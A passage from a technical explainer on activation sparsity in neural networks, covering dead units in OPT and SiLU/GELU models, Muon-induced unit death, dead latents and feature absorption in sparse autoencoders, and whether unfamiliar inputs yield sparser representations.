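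The other inputs add noise, but the weighted sum can average out much of it because each class contains many units, from about 60 in class C to about 560 in class A. The circuit stopped working well when about ten or more of the 100 inputs were on at once.

Other weighted sums of the same four classes give other functions, including XOR. In Newgas's example, XOR needs weights of up to 13.3, while reading a single input needs weights of at most 4. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore usually learn to read the single input when either function would fit its training data.

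This circuit has no small code for each feature. Every unit contributes to every AND, even when the layer had enough units to give each pair of inputs its own. Earlier theoretical constructions set most weights to zero to limit the noise in each unit. Newgas argues that the dense circuit is more accurate when few inputs are on, because averaging over many more units outweighs the extra noise in each one. The argument is approximate and concerns very large layers. In the sparse construction that Newgas uses for comparison, the share of non-zero weights is (log m)²/√d for m inputs and d units. With 100 inputs, 1,000 units and natural logarithms, that share is about two thirds, so the construction would hardly be sparse at this size.

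Training may not be necessary to produce the useful pattern of zeros. When Newgas froze a first layer of 10,000 units at its random starting weights and trained only the weighted sums, the sums used the units in a similar way. The two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. So if a probe can read the AND of two features from a ReLU layer, that is weak evidence that training built a circuit for it, unless the same probe does worse on an untrained layer.

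## Does the on/off reading carry over to current language models?

The on/off reading works well in language models with ReLU units, where researchers have used it to find units that respond to single words or to positions in a text. Most current models use smoother activation functions that almost never output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for "off". Their choice can greatly change how many units count as off.

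### Words and positions in OPT

The OPT models that Voita and colleagues studied use ReLU and have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units were dead across the dataset. Dead units were common in the first half of the networks and almost absent from the second. Larger models had more dead units. In the layers with the most dead units, the other units also activated least often.

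Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough units for some to respond to only one pattern each. Later layers, they suggest, represent finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the units. This would explain why the live units in early layers activate so rarely. It explains the dead units less well, because training could have used them for something else, unless they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data.

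The 350-million-parameter model had no dead units. It normalises activations after its attention and feed-forward blocks, while the other models do so before them. This exception shows that neither ReLU nor size guarantees dead units, but a single case can't prove that the order of normalisation is the cause.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors like the one for "weather" described earlier. No layer detects more than about 1,500 different tokens, but together the layers detect over 10,000 because each detects mostly new ones. Voita and colleagues also compared the vector that each detector adds to the residual stream with the model's vocabulary. The "weather" unit promotes likely next words, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather". Over 80% of the detectors suppress the words that trigger them. This comparison shows whether a detector promotes or suppresses a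 word, but we can't tell how much that affects the model's predictions without an ablation.

Other units respond to position, regardless of the text's content. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten units each come on for certain ranges of positions. The ranges are shifted copies of one another and together cover the whole text, so which of the ten are on indicates the position fairly accurately. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no such units, though some of their units depended on position in simpler ways, such as coming on only before a certain point.

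To find these units, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a unit's state and the token's position in texts of 2,048 tokens, and kept the units that scored above 0.05. This rule misses some units that depend entirely on position. For example, a unit that is on for exactly the first ten positions has only about 0.045 bits of mutual information, because it is off almost everywhere.

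### Units that never quite reach zero

Two common replacements for ReLU are

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z) and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both resemble ReLU for large positive or negative pre-activations and differ from it near zero.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
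| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.048 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |

Many current models also use gated layers like those of the L1-trained models described earlier, but with a smooth function in place of the gate's ReLU. In the version called SwiGLU, the output is

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where g and u are two sets of incoming weights. The output can have either sign, and it is close to zero whenever one of the two factors is.

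*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a GELU unit that shows how much the threshold matters. On a collection of simple stories, its pre-activation has a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. It reaches 3.5 to 3.9 on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered", and falls to around −7 on "is" and "are". If the pre-activations were normally distributed, the share of tokens that leave the unit "off" would be

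| Rule for "off" | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Pre-activation is zero or negative | 97% |
| Output is within 0.1 of zero | 71% |
| Output is within 0.01 of zero | 27% |
| Output is within 0.001 of zero | 10% |
| Output is exactly zero | 0% |

The real distribution is skewed, so these shares are only illustrative. With SiLU and the same pre-activations, the share within 0.1 of zero would be 11% instead of 71%.

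A strict threshold also changes which tokens count as off. The unit's output has a magnitude below one billionth for "is" and "are", but is −0.046 for a token at the mean. Under the strictest thresholds, the tokens that give the most negative inputs to the unit therefore count as off, but ordinary tokens don't.

A near-zero output can matter because the next step multiplies it by an outgoing weight. An output of −0.046 with an outgoing weight of 50 contributes −2.3, which is larger in size than the 1 contributed by an output of 2 with a weight of 0.5. Small outputs can also add up. Each layer of Llama-2-7B, a model with SiLU gates, has 11,008 units. If each contributed −0.001 to the same coordinate of the residual stream, the total would be about −11. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.1 in size.

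*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) offers some evidence that these small values matter collectively. The paper examines TEAL, a method that saves computation by setting low-magnitude activations to zero, and reports that this shifts the model's hidden representations. On 50 sample prompts, a correction designed to offset the shift brought the representations closer to those of the unaltered model.

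### Two ways to count dead units without zeros

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested whether quantisation produces dead units. Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, here 8 or 4 instead of 16. They counted a ReLU unit as dead if it output exactly zero throughout a dataset, and a GELU or SiLU unit as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. They examined the first, middle and last blocks of each model. The table gives the share of dead units in two of these blocks.

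| Model | Function | First block, 16-bit | First block, 4-bit | Middle block, 16-bit | Middle block, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 23.43% | 0.24% | 0.35% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 21.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

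Quantisation barely changed the number of dead units, but the units that were dead afterwards may not be the same ones as before. The number is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. With 8-bit weights, Phi-2's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell by 17%, while its share of dead units stayed the same.

The large differences between models may come partly from the criterion, which counts a unit as dead if its output stays within 0.1 of zero. Singh and Sajjad suspect that SiLU explains the low counts in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A GELU unit's output stays within that range for all pre-activations below about −1.5, but a SiLU unit's does so only below about −3.5. A SiLU unit with a constant pre-activation of −2 would output −0.24 on every input, so it would count as alive even though its output carries no information about the input. A GELU unit that output −0.09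 for one class and 0.09 for another would separate the classes perfectly but count as dead.

Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, instead looked for units that both receive little training signal and have small outputs. They studied models trained with Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that has become popular for large language models. Muon keeps a running average M of a weight matrix's gradients and factorises it as

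M = UΣVᵀ,

where Σ contains the strengths of the matrix's main directions. It then discards Σ and updates the weights along UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

This doesn't give every unit an equal update. Each row of the matrix holds one unit's incoming weights, and when the matrix has more rows than columns, some rows of UVᵀ can be very short. For example, if M has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0), the third unit's update is about a hundredth the size of the others'. The unit changes little, continues to get weak gradients and falls further behind the others.

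A unit's leverage is the squared length of its row in UVᵀ. In the models that Dewulf and colleagues trained with Muon, the units formed two groups, one with leverage near the average and one with leverage near zero. When they rescaled the updates so that all rows had the same length, the near-zero group disappeared.

They then looked for dead units in two published models, keeping the weights fixed and accumulating gradients over 1,000 steps. They counted a unit as dead on a dataset if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both of its incoming weight matrices and its typical output was below 5% of the layer's median.

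- In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters and GELU gates, about 5,630 of 524,288 units met the criterion, or 1.1%. Most were in the early layers. After layer ten, fewer than 0.1% of each layer's units were dead.
- In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 units in the first layer met it, or 28.6%. The later layers divide their units among many small experts, whose weight matrices have more columns than rows, so Muon gives their units equal updates.

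These units are quiet compared with the rest of their layer, but their outputs need not be zero and they can still receive some gradient. More than 99% of them met the criterion on every dataset tested, including web text, code and mathematics, so they don't seem to be specialized units that become more active on a particular kind of text. Dewulf and colleagues call this check preliminary, partly because a unit can also have a weak gradient when it has already learned a stable feature.

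Their own optimiser, Aurora, keeps the rows equal and prevented these deaths in their experiments. At 1.1 billion parameters, it raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 29.7 to 38.8, but the average over eight tests rose only from 56.0 to 57.2. Since Aurora also changes the updates of living units, we can't attribute these gains to preventing deaths.

### Exact zeros from a second network

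Sparse autoencoders bring exact zeros back, even for a model that has none. For an activation vector x, a common design computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

then reconstructs x from z. Each entry of z is a latent, and training encourages most latents to be zero on any input. Researchers hope that a latent is on when a particular feature is present and off when it is absent. The zeros belong to the autoencoder, so a second autoencoder trained on the same model can give a different on/off pattern.

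Many latents in sparse autoencoders are dead, meaning they never come on. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on different models. Almost no latents were dead for the language model GPT-2, while 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

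The cause lies in the activations. If w is a latent's incoming weights and μ is the average activation vector, the latent's pre-activation at the start of training is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first term is the same for every input. In AlphaFold3, some coordinates are large and nearly constant, so this term dominates. A latent is therefore off for every input if it points away from μ, and on for every input if it points strongly towards μ. The common component we saw in an untrained transformer keeps ReLU units below zero in the same way.

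Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the overall size of the variation around it. They estimate that the share of latents with a negative pre-activation on all of 100,000 samples is

Φ(−4.26/γ).

This is practically zero at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is about the value of γ for AlphaFold3. Their autoencoders also use TopK, which keeps only the k largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. If 64 of 8,192 latents can be on at once, a similar formula predicts that 98% are dead at the start, the same share that they measured for AlphaFold3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share dead at the start was 0.82 for latents with negative pre-activations and 0.89 for those that were not among the k largest.

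Training can in principle fix this by moving b towards μ, but in tests on artificial data with γ of 30 or more, b had covered only 50–70% of the distance after two million steps. Starting b at the centre of the activations works much better. It reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none for ESM3, a protein model. On ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

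Removing the supposed cause removed the effect, which is strong evidence for the explanation. But latents can be dead for other reasons too. In the genome model Evo1, 73% of latents were still dead at the start after centring. Four of its 4,096 main directions contain 99% of the variation, so only latents aligned with those four can be among the top k.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame similarity between the feature directions instead. They built artificial activations from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When the directions shared a large common part, TopK autoencoders lost over 95% of their latents, while a design with a different penalty lost about 41%.

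This test may not separate the two explanations. If the 16 active features all had a value of 1, their common parts would add up to nearly the same vector for every input. The average would then be about 12 times as large as the variation around it, a ratio high enough for γ to predict many deaths. Centring the artificial activations would show how much of the loss remains.

### A zero when the feature is present

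A latent that isn't dead can also be off when its feature is present, a problem called feature absorption. This happens when one feature implies another, as "mentions France" implies "mentions a country".

Let p and q be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose a sentence about France has the activation p + q, and a sentence about another country has the activation p. An autoencoder could use one latent for p and another for q, in which case both would be on for the France sentence, with a total activation of 2. Alternatively, it could use one latent for p and another for the combined direction (p + q)/√2. The second latent alone would then reconstruct the France sentence, with an activation of about 1.41.

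Both solutions reconstruct every sentence perfectly, but an L1 penalty favours the second because its total activation is smaller. TopK also favours it because it leaves room for another latent to be active. A ReLU encoder can produce the second solution exactly if the "country" latent has incoming weights p − q, which give it a pre-activation of 1 for other countries and 0 for France.

The "country" latent now appears to detect countries but misses France. Its zero therefore doesn't always mean "no country", although the information is still in the other latent. The rule "at least one of the two latents is on" still identifies every sentence about a country, and by the earlier proof on exact splits, so does a linear probe. In practice, it is hard to find every latent that has absorbed part of the feature, because a country feature could lose France to one latent, Japan to another, and so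 on.

Chaudhry and colleagues mention two remedies from other research. One penalises latents whose directions are too similar. The other, called a Matryoshka autoencoder, trains small sets of latents nested inside larger ones, so the small sets must learn general features without relying on the more specific latents.

### Are unfamiliar or difficult inputs sparser?

If a model has fewer useful features for an unfamiliar input, fewer units might activate. A layer's sparsity could then indicate how unfamiliar an input is to the model. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a relationship of this kind, but its measure of sparsity doesn't count zeros.

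They examined the last hidden state, the residual stream at the end of the final layer for the last token of the prompt. Their main measure, top-k energy, is the share of the vector's squared length in its largest k% of coordinates:

(sum of h² over the largest k%) / (sum of h² over all coordinates).

A vector with one coordinate equal to 3 and nine equal to 1 has a top-10% energy of 9/18, or 50%, although none of its coordinates is zero. A vector with five ones and five zeros has a top-10% energy of 20%. Top-k energy therefore measures how concentrated a vector is, and it can rise while the number of zeros falls.

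Jin and colleagues tested four kinds of difficulty, mainly on the Qwen2.5 models:

- On 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, concentration rose with each level. The correlation was above 0.89 in size for all three measures they used.
- On 10,000 other mathematics problems, it also rose with difficulty, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷.
- On multiple-choice questions, it rose when they increased the number of options from 10 to 15 and then 20.
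- When the accompanying text contradicted what the model had learned, top-5% energy was about 0.06 higher than when the text was truthful.
- On reasoning problems, it rose as they lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The tiny p-values may make the relationship look stronger than it is. With 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce them, and it would explain only about 5% of the variation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual examples, so it wouldn't be a reliable warning about any one question.

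Prompt length is also a confound, because adding options or background text makes a prompt longer as well as harder, and difficult mathematics problems may be longer too. The test with contradictory text mostly avoids this problem, since both versions include a text. But the last hidden state also determines the model's next token, so its shape may depend on the answer the model is about to give or its confidence, as well as on how familiar the question is.

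To study familiarity directly, Jin and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial set of facts and rules. At 2,500 steps, the largest model was 81% accurate on memorised facts, 63% on familiar combinations of rules and 38% on unfamiliar ones. Top-5% energy for these three groups was 29.6%, 29.8% and 30.1%. The order fits their account, but the values differ by at most half a percentage point, and smaller models showed no clear trend. The measure changed far more during training, rising from about 27.5% to nearly 32% and then falling to about 28%.

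They also used concentration to choose worked examples of similar difficulty for a model's prompt. With these examples, the model solved 76.6% of the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.2% for an existing method. The difference is seven problems, too few to show that concentration helps.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce sparser activations, and in a model with exact zeros they can turn on more units. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduces a language model design whose units can output exactly zero, and tests it on a random eight-letter word repeated eight times. In the second layer, 4.0% to 7.5% of units were nonzero while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5% were nonzero once the word had become predictable. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, because they measured a different kind of sparsity in a different part of the network, and a word that has just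 appeared in the prompt isn't familiar in the same sense as one from the training data.

The number of active units may matter less than which ones they are. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) proposes a method for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. It collects the units that known training texts activate, N_mem, and computes the share of them that a new text x also activates:

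s(x) = |N(x) ∩ N_mem| / |N_mem|.

It then calculates the same share for units activated by texts known to be outside the training data. The comparison matters because a text that activates many units would raise both shares. Even so, a difference between the shares can reflect subject matter rather than familiarity. If the known training texts are mostly about sport and the others are mostly about medicine, an article about football will have more active units in common with the first group whether or not the model was trained on it.
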